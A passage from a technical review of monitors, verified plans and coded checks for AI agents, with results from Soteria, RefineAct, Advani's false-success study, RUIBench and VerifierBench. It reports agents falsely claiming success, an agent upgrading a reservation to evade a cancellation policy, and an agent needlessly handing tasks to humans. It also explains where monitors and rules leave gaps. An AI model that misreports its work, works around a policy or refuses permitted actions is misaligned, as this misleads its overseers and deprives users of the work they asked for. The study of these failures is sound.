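The verifier also proves that each call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan can't get stuck. If the two guards in "Check rules" were "fewer than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", neither would be true for a passenger who had booked exactly 24 hours ago, so the verifier would reject the plan.

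Dafny, an automated program verifier, produces the proofs, and the planner gets eight retries. If no version passes, the system continues with the best partly verified plan. To keep plans simple, the system supplies already verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans and 38 of 60 passed without them.

Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop. CaMeLoT, which translates plans for a conventional model checker, accepts loops but treats each one as if it could end after any number of rounds. Nikolaou and colleagues note that this can cause CaMeLoT to reject safe plans.

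### What Soteria's runtime monitor adds

The proof covers only runs that follow the plan, and the model carrying it out may depart from it, so Soteria also runs a monitor alongside the model. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the extended trace satisfies the rules. If the agent tries to cancel without checking the flown status, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message identifying the required check. The agent also receives the rest of the plan, so it can return to verified steps.

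After the call, the monitor checks the result against the postcondition in the tool's contract. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that isn't marked as cancelled, the run ends, because the proof assumed the contract was true. When the agent finishes, the monitor tests rules that require a later action, such as a rule that the agent must read back every file it has written.

The researchers tested the system on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming jobs. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other guardrails, including AgentSpec. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best of the four alternatives in each case.

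| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

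Soteria scored highest in all 12 comparisons. It also had 100 percent conformance in all of them, meaning no run broke a rule. The best figure for any alternative was 93 percent.

An ablation, in which the researchers added the parts one by one, shows where the improvement came from. These are the results on the airline tasks:

| System | GPT-5.4 mini, completed | GPT-5.4 mini, completed without violations | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, completed without violations |
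|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| With verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Verification alone added two points for one model and nothing for the other, while the monitor added 10 and 24 points. Nearly all of GPT-5.4 mini's plans passed verification, so most of the remaining violations probably came from the model departing from a good plan.

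The ablation doesn't include a monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much of the result in the last row depends on the plan. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which enforces rules at runtime and has no plan. Over five runs with GPT-5.4 mini, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent success and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria was limited to three planning retries to save money, but its conformance was still 100 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for AgentSpec.

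The plan seems to help more when the agent is too cautious. On the retail tasks, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required change in 57 percent of the tasks that called for one. With a plan that named the change and its arguments, it made the change every time. This effect probably explains much of the jump from 46.5 to 90.4 percent. It wouldn't show up in the ablation, which covers two smaller models on other tasks.

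Planning costs money, especially in a conversation, where Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average under Soteria, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What 100 percent conformance means

The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so if it works, conformance to any rule that forbids an action is perfect by design. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't show whether the rules express the airline's policy.

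While auditing the results, the researchers corrected rules that misstated the policy and added missing ones. Fixing known errors was sensible, but it means the final rules were partly based on the test tasks. New tasks might expose further errors.

The published list still contains a few formulas that are too permissive. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but one formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay the cancellation rate for a delay and still conform. Another formula lets any insured passenger cancel, although the researchers' own example plan requires a health or weather reason.

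A third gap is that none of the 24 airline rules forbids upgrading a reservation in order to cancel it. The unguarded GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have blocked that run because the agent hadn't checked the flown status. But an agent that checked the flown status and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade would pass.

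Conformance also doesn't measure whether the work gets done, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks (30.2 percent) without a guardrail and 8 (18.6 percent) with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. The paper counts only tasks completed without violations, and by that measure Soteria did better, with 8 tasks against 5.

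Whether a user would agree depends on which rules the agent broke. Some Toolathlon rules prevent serious harm, such as the ban on deleting resources from a live system. Others are precautions, such as listing a folder before moving a file. An agent that skips the listing but moves the right file to the right place has broken a rule and still done what its user asked. The totals don't separate the two kinds of violation, and for many office jobs the five extra completed tasks could be worth more than the precautions.

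### Preconditions built from the user's request

Soteria needs a written policy and a few hours of human work for each domain. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, derive the rules from the user's request instead. Their example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." One language model extracts the goal and its conditions, and another turns them into a plan in the logic programming language Prolog:

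| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known |
| Transfer $500 to Alice | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

The steps form a chain because the first step's postcondition is the second step's precondition. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, RefineAct blocks the call and prompts it to check the balance. RefineAct also requests the user's confirmation before the transfer and blocks the agent from declaring the job finished until the last postcondition is recorded.

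The chain enforces the right order but omits the user's condition. The second step only requires the balance to be known, when it should require a balance above $1,000. If the account holds $600, the transfer still passes the precondition check, and only the confirmation can stop it. The extracted goal includes the threshold, so the error arises when the second model turns the goal into steps.

Batole and colleagues tested the system on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77 to 39 percent, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. RefineAct sent back 27 percent of the actions that the agent proposed, and in 68 percent of those cases the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts. After three failed attempts, the agent could go ahead with its last proposal anyway,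 unless that proposal was to finish, so an agent that keeps proposing unacceptable actions can still carry one out.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the checks. The paper used two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and o1, but gives conflicting accounts of which one ran the agent. The implementation section names o1, while the evaluation and the discussion of limitations name GPT-4o mini. If o1 ran only the agent with RefineAct, the comparison is partly between two models. Even if GPT-4o mini ran both agents, only one had a plan written by o1.

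RefineAct's more basic weakness is that it records an action's postcondition as true and marks the step as complete when it approves the action. Batole and colleagues describe the balance as known once the lookup has succeeded, but their method has no step that examines the result. If the lookup times out, RefineAct can still record "the balance is known" and make the transfer available. If the bank then refuses the transfer, RefineAct also records "the transfer is complete", so the agent passes the final check and can tell the user that Alice has her money.

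## What the monitor sees: system state, sensors or the agent's report

RefineAct records a transfer as complete when it approves the transfer, so the record is the same whether or not the bank moves the money. Most monitors do look at some evidence after the action, which may be a file, a camera image, a tool's reply or a sentence the agent wrote. Some of these are better evidence than others.

### Four kinds of evidence

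The table ranks the evidence for the invoice job, starting with the best.

| Evidence | Example | How it can differ from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct read of the system | A listing of the archive folder | The check lists the wrong folder, or a copy that hasn't updated yet |
| Sensor estimate | The amount on a scanned paper invoice, as text-recognition software reads it | The software mistakes a 7 for a 1 |
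| Record of tool results | The mail tool's reply, "message accepted" | The message bounces a minute later |
| The agent's own words | "I've sent Dana the total" | The agent never called the mail tool |

A direct read of the system state is exact and current. A sensor estimate is also current, but it is approximate. The record of tool results is exact, but each entry describes the moment the tool returned, and later events can make it out of date. The agent's report is the weakest evidence because the model that did the work writes it, usually from that same record, so it rarely contains new facts and can introduce errors.

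Even a direct read of system state confirms only the fact it reads. For example, `total_emailed` reads the sent-mail list, which is conclusive evidence of what the mail software accepted but weaker evidence of what reached Dana.

Repeating a measurement often doesn't make a sensor's estimate more accurate. If the text-recognition software misreads a blurred 7 once, it will probably misread it every time. When the agent's total and the monitor's sum both use that software, the two figures match and the check passes even though both are wrong.

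The ranking applies to conditions on the current state. A condition on the trace, such as "no file outside July moved", still needs the record of tool calls. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes a similar point about OSWorld, a desktop-task benchmark that scores agents only on the final state.

The order can also change when a sensor's view is blocked. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot jobs, tells its planning agent to treat the current image as the evidence of what happened. It makes an exception for bins, boxes and deep pots because the image can't show what is inside them. For these, the agent should rely on the report from the component that moved the arm.

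### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani's June 2026 study of false success measures how often an agent claims to have completed a task when the environment state shows that it hasn't.

The study uses two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, the final database determines whether a run failed, and a set of search patterns determines whether the agent's closing message claimed success. A human check of 200 failed runs agreed with those labels 91.5 percent of the time. On AppWorld, the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so no message needs interpreting, and the benchmark's tests show whether the agent was right.

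In 1,425 of the study's 1,879 AppWorld failures, or 75.8 percent, the agent wrote the status "success". Advani excluded two agent designs that never write "fail", and every run that stopped without writing a status. The two remaining designs had 1,042 runs without a status. If these all count as failures, the share falls to about 49 percent.

In the same data, the two designs wrote "success" in the status field 2,014 times, and about 71 percent of those entries were false. But the agents ran on GPT-4o and other models of its generation, which failed most of the tasks, so a "success" from a current agent is probably much more reliable.

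The τ²-bench runs used newer models, and the share of failures that were false successes varied widely among them. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. On AppWorld, the share ranged from 67 to 89 percent.

False successes accounted for nearly half of the failures in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer can also inspect the state. An agent may be less likely to claim it has fixed a phone if the customer can see that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

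### Why the judges missed them

Advani gave five LLM judges a mixture of τ²-bench runs and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, here the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.64 with any of the prompts, which included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, so the message seems to have misled it. The judges also rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. An evaluator that reads only the transcript, such as the one behind Claude Code's `/goal`, could make the same mistake, though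 these judges are now well behind the best current models.

The AppWorld result is weaker evidence against judges than Advani suggests. The best reported AUROC was 0.54, but every run in that test was a failure, and the task was to separate runs where the agent falsely claimed success from runs where it admitted failure. A perfect judge of task completion would answer "not completed" every time and score about 0.5.

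Simple classifiers did better on τ²-bench. They count words and pairs of words, such as "been successfully", and learn which ones tend to appear in false successes. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data and classified a run in about a millisecond. The AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful because it also counts separating false claims from admitted failures, which the status field already does.

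According to Advani, if a company reviewed the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier would find 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. Judging by the published precision figures, however, false successes made up about 7 percent of the classifier's test runs and about 45 percent of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its runs could therefore have found only about 22 percent of the false successes. The AUROC figures don't depend on the share of false successes in this way, so the classifier is still better, but by less than the 72 and 13 percent figures suggest.

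Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at that rate were good, and its AUROC dropped below 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, caution that failing runs tend to be longer, so a detector can score well without picking up anything about what went wrong. Advani recommends using classifiers only to choose which runs to review, and a direct comparison with the environment when more is at stake.

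### Coded checks and LLM judges on desktop tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reading system state directly helps. It includes 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications, with an average of about seven coded checks per task. The checks read saved files, databases and the applications' programming interfaces.

The researchers compared the coded checks and an LLM judge with human reviewers on 120 finished runs, using the same checklist for both. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the relevant steps, and examined the screenshots from those steps.

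| Agreement with the human reviewers | Coded checks | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole task | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| On single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The judge missed errors that were small or off the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells, but it typed both words into one. The screenshot looked almost right, but a program that read the workbook could check the exact contents of each cell. In tasks that used a terminal, the decisive error message had often scrolled out of view.

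The code failed when its author misunderstood where the application keeps its data. In the photo program darktable, an agent correctly created a tag and attached it to three images. The check looked for the tag in `library.db`, but this version of darktable stores tag definitions in `data.db`. The query produced a missing-table error, which the verifier counted as a failure on four of the ten criteria, although the correct verdict was "unknown".

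Layout is also hard to check with code. In the diagram program Draw.io, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to detect whether the arrow visibly connects them.

The comparison favors code in two ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because code couldn't check every criterion, and a judge would have had the advantage on those tasks. They also repaired the coded checks before comparing them with the judge. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with people 85.2 percent of the time, about six points more than the judge. After the repairs, the lead was 15 points.

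To find errors to repair, the system compared the code's verdicts with an LLM judge's on 450 easy practice tasks. The two disagreed on 159. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the code and fixed 68. So a judge that is too unreliable to give the final verdict can still help find bugs in the checks, although this method can't find an error that the code and the judge both make.

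The experiment also changes both the type of monitor and its input, because the code reads the application's state and the judge reads screenshots. A judge with access to the workbook might have noticed the empty cell. But more data isn't always enough. Advani's judges did little better when they had the full task specification. In *PROBE* (2026), which audits whether agents follow a company's policies, an LLM judge agreed with human annotators at close to the rate of chance on 207 cases, while the annotators disagreed with each other only once.

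### Code-as-Monitor

A robot's monitor usually can't read the state of the world from a database. *Code-as-Monitor*, from December 2024, was an early attempt to write coded checks on camera data. It works like this:

1. GPT-4o looks at images from two cameras and writes the next subgoal, along with the conditions that must hold during the movement and at the end.
2. For each condition, a second model finds the relevant objects or parts in the images. Depth data places them in three dimensions, and the system reduces each one to a few points, which it may join into a line or a surface.
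3. GPT-4o looks at the images again, now with these shapes drawn on and numbered, and writes a function that takes the points' positions. The function returns true or false, with a reason for any failure.
4. A tracking program follows the points while the robot moves, and the function runs on their current positions. If it detects a violation, the robot stops and GPT-4o uses the reason to plan again.

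Suppose the robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it to the stove. One condition is that the pan stays level, to within 15 degrees. With three tracked points *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ on the pan, a function can calculate

*n* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*p*₃ − *p*₁)

tilt = arccos(|*n*_z| / |*n*|)

where *n* is perpendicular to the pan's surface and *n*_z is its vertical component. If the tilt exceeds 15 degrees, the robot can level the pan before the lobster slides out. Another condition limits the distance between the lobster and the pan. A violation of that one means the lobster has already left the pan, and the robot has to retrieve it. The same kind of code therefore catches some failures in advance and others afterward.

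The language model writes the function once per subgoal, so the system doesn't have to wait for a model each time it checks. The main comparison was with DoReMi, an earlier method that repeatedly asks a model whether anything has gone wrong in the current image. The researchers used GPT-4o for both. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | Basic controller | With DoReMi | With Code-as-Monitor |
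|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three blocks, with a 30% chance of a drop at each step | 21.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| Stack three blocks, with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 15.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Sweep about half of 40 blocks into an area | 0% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Pour tea, with no disturbance | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Move a transparent object that shifts during the grasp (real robot) | 0% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

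The largest gain was in sweeping, where the code counted the points inside the area while the model had to estimate the number from a picture. In the tea task, false alarms made DoReMi do worse than having no monitor. That comparison covers only ten runs per method, but DoReMi also failed in all 30 runs with a disturbance.

The paper doesn't report how often the monitor's verdicts were correct. It treats that measure as inapplicable to code that runs continuously. The robot succeeded more often with the monitor, but the success rates don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

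The monitor can detect only what moves the tracked points. If a robot pulls a stuck drawer in the wrong direction, nothing moves, so the positions look normal. The paper also mentions a tap that isn't quite closed, which the monitor can miss because the points on the handle don't capture running water or its sound.

### What later robot work has changed

Some newer systems add the missing data. *ForceHarness* (2026) gives general-purpose models calibrated force readings from the robot's wrist, so a check can cover contact as well as position.

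Other monitors can return more than true or false. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes HexaAnything, whose checks can return pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked or safety stop. "Insufficient evidence" would suit the robot that can't see into the bin. Code-as-Monitor's function has to return true or false even when a hand is covering the object.

Vision models have improved since GPT-4o, but they still have trouble judging contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well such models recognize whether a robot has succeeded. On assembly tasks that depend on contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When the images were ambiguous, the models tended to report success.

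Many recent monitors look for warning signs in the internal activity of the network that controls the robot, or in another model's predictions of what will happen next, rather than checking readable conditions. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on this kind of alarm saves time. They restored a simulated robot to saved moments in its runs, then compared letting it continue against having it try a scripted recovery. They separately calculated how much time stopping and starting again would take.

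If each alarm restarts the run, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of good runs before needless restarts took more time than it saved. This percentage is low because good runs far outnumber failures in these tests, and a failed run wastes only the time until it reaches its step limit. It would be higher if failures caused damage. A monitor that explains the problem, as Code-as-Monitor's does, may also allow a quicker response than restarting.

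### Accurate action checks and wrong task verdicts

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways for an agent to control a robot arm, using 30 tasks such as building a chain of dominoes and inserting a graphics card. The agent has to decide when it has finished, since reaching the goal doesn't end the episode. The benchmark scores the physical result separately.

Both agents were current, and both often got this decision wrong. In simulation, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 ended 82.1 percent of its failed episodes by claiming that the task was complete. Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9 percent of its failed episodes.

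The researchers then added checks that ran after each grasp and each placement, using only the robot's own readings and its cameras. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6 percent of the time overall, with 97.3 percent for grasps and 80.0 percent for placements. One version told the agent when an action had failed, and another also retried the action. Each version ran for 60 episodes, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

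| Version | Successful episodes | Failed episodes | Failed episodes with a completion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failures reported | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failures reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

Reporting the failures removed one false claim. Retrying lowered the percentage further, but only because more episodes failed, and there were more false claims than with no check. Only 2 of 32 retries fixed a failed grasp. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows no sign of a large one.

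Accurate checks on individual actions can still leave the verdict on the task wrong, for several reasons. The most basic is that the goal may depend on how the results fit together. On the real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and declared the task complete. Checks on each placement can pass every domino even if the chain won't topple. Similarly, if an agent correctly moves 13 of 14 invoices, checks on those moves won't reveal the one it forgot.

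A later action can also undo an earlier one. In a simulated episode, Codex knocked over a domino while handling the others. The check on that domino's placement could have been correct when it ran.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of checks. If four independent placement checks are each right 80 percent of the time, all four will be right only about 41 percent of the time.

Reaching a subgoal is weak evidence of success for similar reasons. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write programs for robots, 89 of 491 failed attempts met the conditions for at least one subgoal.

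An agent may also have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. Codex mentioned the fallen domino in its closing message and claimed success anyway. Bai and colleagues took the last images from episodes where an agent had claimed success and gave them to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh session, with the instructions but not the history. It identified 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's, and it confirmed at least 95 percent of the true ones. Codex was running the same model, so the model could often identify the failure when it hadn't just done the work. The agents also made most of their false claims without taking a final look at the scene.

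A fresh check of the whole task therefore seems more promising than further checks on single actions, but it needs evidence of whether the goal was met. The researchers left six tasks out of this test because the final images don't reliably show the outcome. In one, the robot has to play a tune on a xylophone. A photograph taken afterward can't show which notes it played, so a monitor would need a recording or a log of the keys it struck.

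## When the check is wrong

A monitor can have all the evidence it needs and still return the wrong result, because whoever wrote it misunderstood the task or made a mistake in the code. Such a monitor can reject good work or accept bad work even when the agent is doing its best for Dana.

### Three kinds of honest error

A missing requirement is a condition of the task that the check doesn't test. `total_emailed` checks only the main recipient, so it passes an email that the agent also copied to a supplier.

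An invented requirement is a condition that the check tests but the task doesn't impose. Suppose a model writes the email check so that it requires the subject "July invoices". The task didn't specify a subject, but the check will reject a good email with the subject "Total for July".

`total_recorded` has a bug. It compares two amounts with `==`, but computers usually store decimal fractions as approximations. In Python, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If `amount` returns numbers stored this way, the check can reject a total that is right to the cent. Adding the amounts as whole cents would fix this.

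Missing requirements in a check cause false acceptances, invented requirements cause false rejections, and bugs can cause either. For example, `invoices_archived` searches for file names that begin with 2026-07. If the files have names like INV-2026-07-014, it finds none. It then tests whether every file in an empty set has reached the archive, which is true, so the check passes before the agent has moved anything.

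People make the same errors. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software fixes that human experts had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of its problems. In 35.5 percent of them, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8 percent they tested functions that the problem description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower, because OpenAI audited problems that its model o3 often failed.

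OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. In some of them, the tests cover so little that an incomplete fix passes.

### VerifierBench

Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench (October 2026) to measure how well language models write checks. For each of 222 tasks, an agent receives the instruction and environment it would need to do the task, but writes a check instead. The benchmark then runs the check on hidden cases, each a correct or incorrect attempt at the task.

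| Hidden cases | Right verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | Pass | 222 |
| Other valid solutions | Pass | 1,344 |
| Ordinary errors | Fail | 2,629 |
| Attacks on the check | Fail | 798 |
| Total | | 4,993 |

Most of the other valid solutions differ from the reference only in presentation, but 504 use a different method or route.

The labels could also be wrong, so Yin and colleagues audited them in six ways:

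1. They ran the source benchmark's own check on every case and compared its verdict with the label.
2. They repeated each run from the same starting state to see whether the verdict changed.
3. They matched every recorded verdict to the exact version of the case and the check.
4. They searched each task for cases that look identical to a check but have opposite labels.
5. They confirmed that the cases expose three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
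6. They altered one condition at a time in the source check and confirmed that the verdict on at least one case changed. The cases detected all 1,410 alterations.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For 35 of these, the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes, so an attempt could get credit for tests that never ran. For another, the check treated a browser that failed to start as evidence that a web page had raised no alert. The remaining labels aren't certain either, since a label and a source check can agree and both be wrong.

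Every model's checks accepted valid work less reliably than they rejected invalid work. Across the 19 models, acceptance ranged from 21.1 to 70.2 percent and rejection from 79.2 to 96.3 percent. These are some of the results:

| Model that wrote the checks | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
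| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

All of these models ran in the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Claude Code, scoring 75.8 and 90.4 percent, the best overall result. Four GPT models did worse in Codex.

The type of task mattered more. Averaged over the models, checks on tool calls accepted 79.2 percent of valid attempts, checks on code changes 40.2 percent, and checks on environment state 27.7 percent. The invoice checks are state checks, and no model's state checks accepted half of the valid attempts. Unclear conventions may explain part of this. In one AppWorld task, GPT-6 Astra's check rejected any solution containing an import statement. The reference solution contains one, but the surviving instructions don't fully specify what form a solution would take.

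### Checks that reject everything

The checks tended to accept either every valid attempt or none, so few of them individually matched the overall acceptance rate of 67 percent. In a separate batch of 222 checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote, 123 accepted every valid attempt, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some. In the records of nine models, Yin and colleagues found that 87.9 to 96.0 percent of false rejections came from checks that failed every case of their task, valid or not.

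A check that rejects every attempt scores 0 percent on valid attempts and 100 percent on invalid ones, so it also inflates the average rejection rate. The GPT-6 Astra batch accepted 64.0 percent of valid attempts and rejected 95.0 percent of invalid ones, but 75 of its checks rejected everything. The other 147, covering two thirds of the tasks, accepted about 97 percent of valid attempts and rejected about 92 percent of invalid ones, so they were slightly better at accepting good work than at rejecting bad work.

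In a banking task, the agent has to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. To catch unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra's check allowed only the tools on a list. The list omitted a tool that looks up the customer's past disputes. That tool only reads data, and the task permits it, but the check classed it as an unsupported change. All nine valid cases used the tool, so the check rejected them all without running them.

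In a retail task, another check identified office items by keyword. Its list included keyboards and chairs but not headphones, so it counted two office items in an order that had three and rejected nine valid attempts.

### Self-tests that only confirm

The agents could test their checks before submitting them. To find out why that didn't help, Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks from 12 tasks. They chose these cases to explain failures, not to estimate how common each cause is. For eight of the checks, including the banking check, the agent never got a correct attempt to pass. The banking agent ran out of test runs, admitted in its final response that the testing was incomplete, and submitted the check anyway.

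For the other eight, the self-tests passed because they tried only attempts that the invented requirement allowed. One task was to fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The agent's check rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The agent's own trial fix edited `query.py`, so it passed. All four valid cases edited an `__init__.py` file that contains ordinary source code, so the check rejected them. More trial fixes to `query.py` wouldn't have revealed the problem. Deliberately bad fixes wouldn't have either, because the check can reject a bad fix for the wrong reason and still appear to work.

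Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort made little difference to its combined score, changing it by at most 1.3 points. In one version of the experiment, however, it raised the number of tasks on which the agent used up its test runs from 4 to 77 out of 127.

### What a pass or a failure means

Suppose GPT-6 Astra writes the checks for 1,000 attempts at a mixture of tasks like VerifierBench's, and 600 of the attempts succeed. Its rates of 67.4 and 94.6 percent give these results:

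| | Check passes | Check doesn't pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt correct | 404 | 196 | 600 |
| Attempt incorrect | 22 | 378 | 400 |

Of the 426 attempts that pass, 404 are correct, or about 95 percent. Of the 574 that don't pass, 196 are correct, or about 34 percent. In general, for a success rate *s*, an acceptance rate *a* for correct work and a rejection rate *r* for incorrect work:

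- Pr(correct | pass) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*))
- Pr(correct | no pass) = *s*(1 − *a*) / (*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*r*)

At other success rates, the same check gives these figures:

| Attempts that succeed | Passes that are correct | Non-passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 4% |
| 60% | 95% | 34% |
| 90% | 99% | 76% |

GPT-6 Astra's state checks alone pass 31.0 percent of correct attempts and reject 98.1 percent of incorrect ones. At a 60 percent success rate, slightly more than half of the rejected attempts would be correct.

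These calculations assume that the benchmark's rates carry over to the user's tasks, and that an agent's real errors are about as easy to catch as the constructed ones. They also assume that whether an attempt succeeds is unrelated to whether its check is good. That is doubtful, since a confusing task can cause both a bad attempt and a bad check. And the figures describe a mixture of many checks. Somebody who runs one check repeatedly probably has one that accepts nearly all correct work or none of it. (The calculation also counts a few invalid attempts that got no verdict as passes, which makes almost no difference.)

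By contrast, agents that check their own finished work are more likely to pass a wrong solution than to reject a correct one. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on a set of command-line tasks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* and tested the first complete solution in each run. About 32 percent of these solutions were correct. The agents' own checks passed 90.25 percent of the correct solutions but detected only 61.43 percent of the wrong ones, so only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed were correct.

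A likely explanation is that the same narrow assumption has opposite effects in the two settings. When an agent relies on it in both the work and the check, wrong work passes, but when the same check is used on somebody else's solution, a valid solution that doesn't fit the assumption fails. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation. In 28.5 percent of the failed engineering programs it analyzes, the program shared an unvalidated assumption or error with the calculations the agent checked it against.

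### Five checks in a row

A plan with five subgoals may need five checks to pass. If each check accepts correct work 67.4 percent of the time, independently of the others, a flawless run passes all five about 14 percent of the time (0.674⁵). This assumes each subgoal is as hard to check as a whole VerifierBench task, but many are easier. At 97 percent per check, a flawless run would pass all five about 86 percent of the time.

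In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a model write tests for three small software services built by another session of the same model. Only 0.7 percent of the tests were wrong, mostly because they required behavior that the specification left open. But a program had to pass every test, so the wrong ones blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

If all five checks always accepted or rejected correct work together, a flawless run would pass 67 percent of the time, instead of the 14 percent expected if they erred independently. When one model writes all five from one reading of the plan, the pass rate is probably somewhere in between.

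When an agent's work is incorrect, correlation between checks makes it more likely that they all miss the error. Suppose five checks test the same result and each misses 5.4 percent of errors. All five miss an error about once in two million cases if they are independent, but 5.4 percent of the time if they make identical mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this effect for ordinary programs, using twelve models and 224 problems. Combining the outputs of three programs gave 0.43 of the gain in reliability that independence would give, and combining five gave 0.44. The fraction fell below 0.3 when one model had written all the programs.

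Retries have a similar problem, because a check that rejects every valid solution will also reject the second and third attempts. If false rejections were random, an agent with three attempts would get correct work past the check about 97 percent of the time. In the GPT-6 Astra batch, 76 checks rejected every valid solution, and retrying could have helped with at most 23 others. A system such as VeriMAP, which already rejected many correct programs, can therefore use up all its retries on work that was right the first time.

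### Testing with several valid solutions

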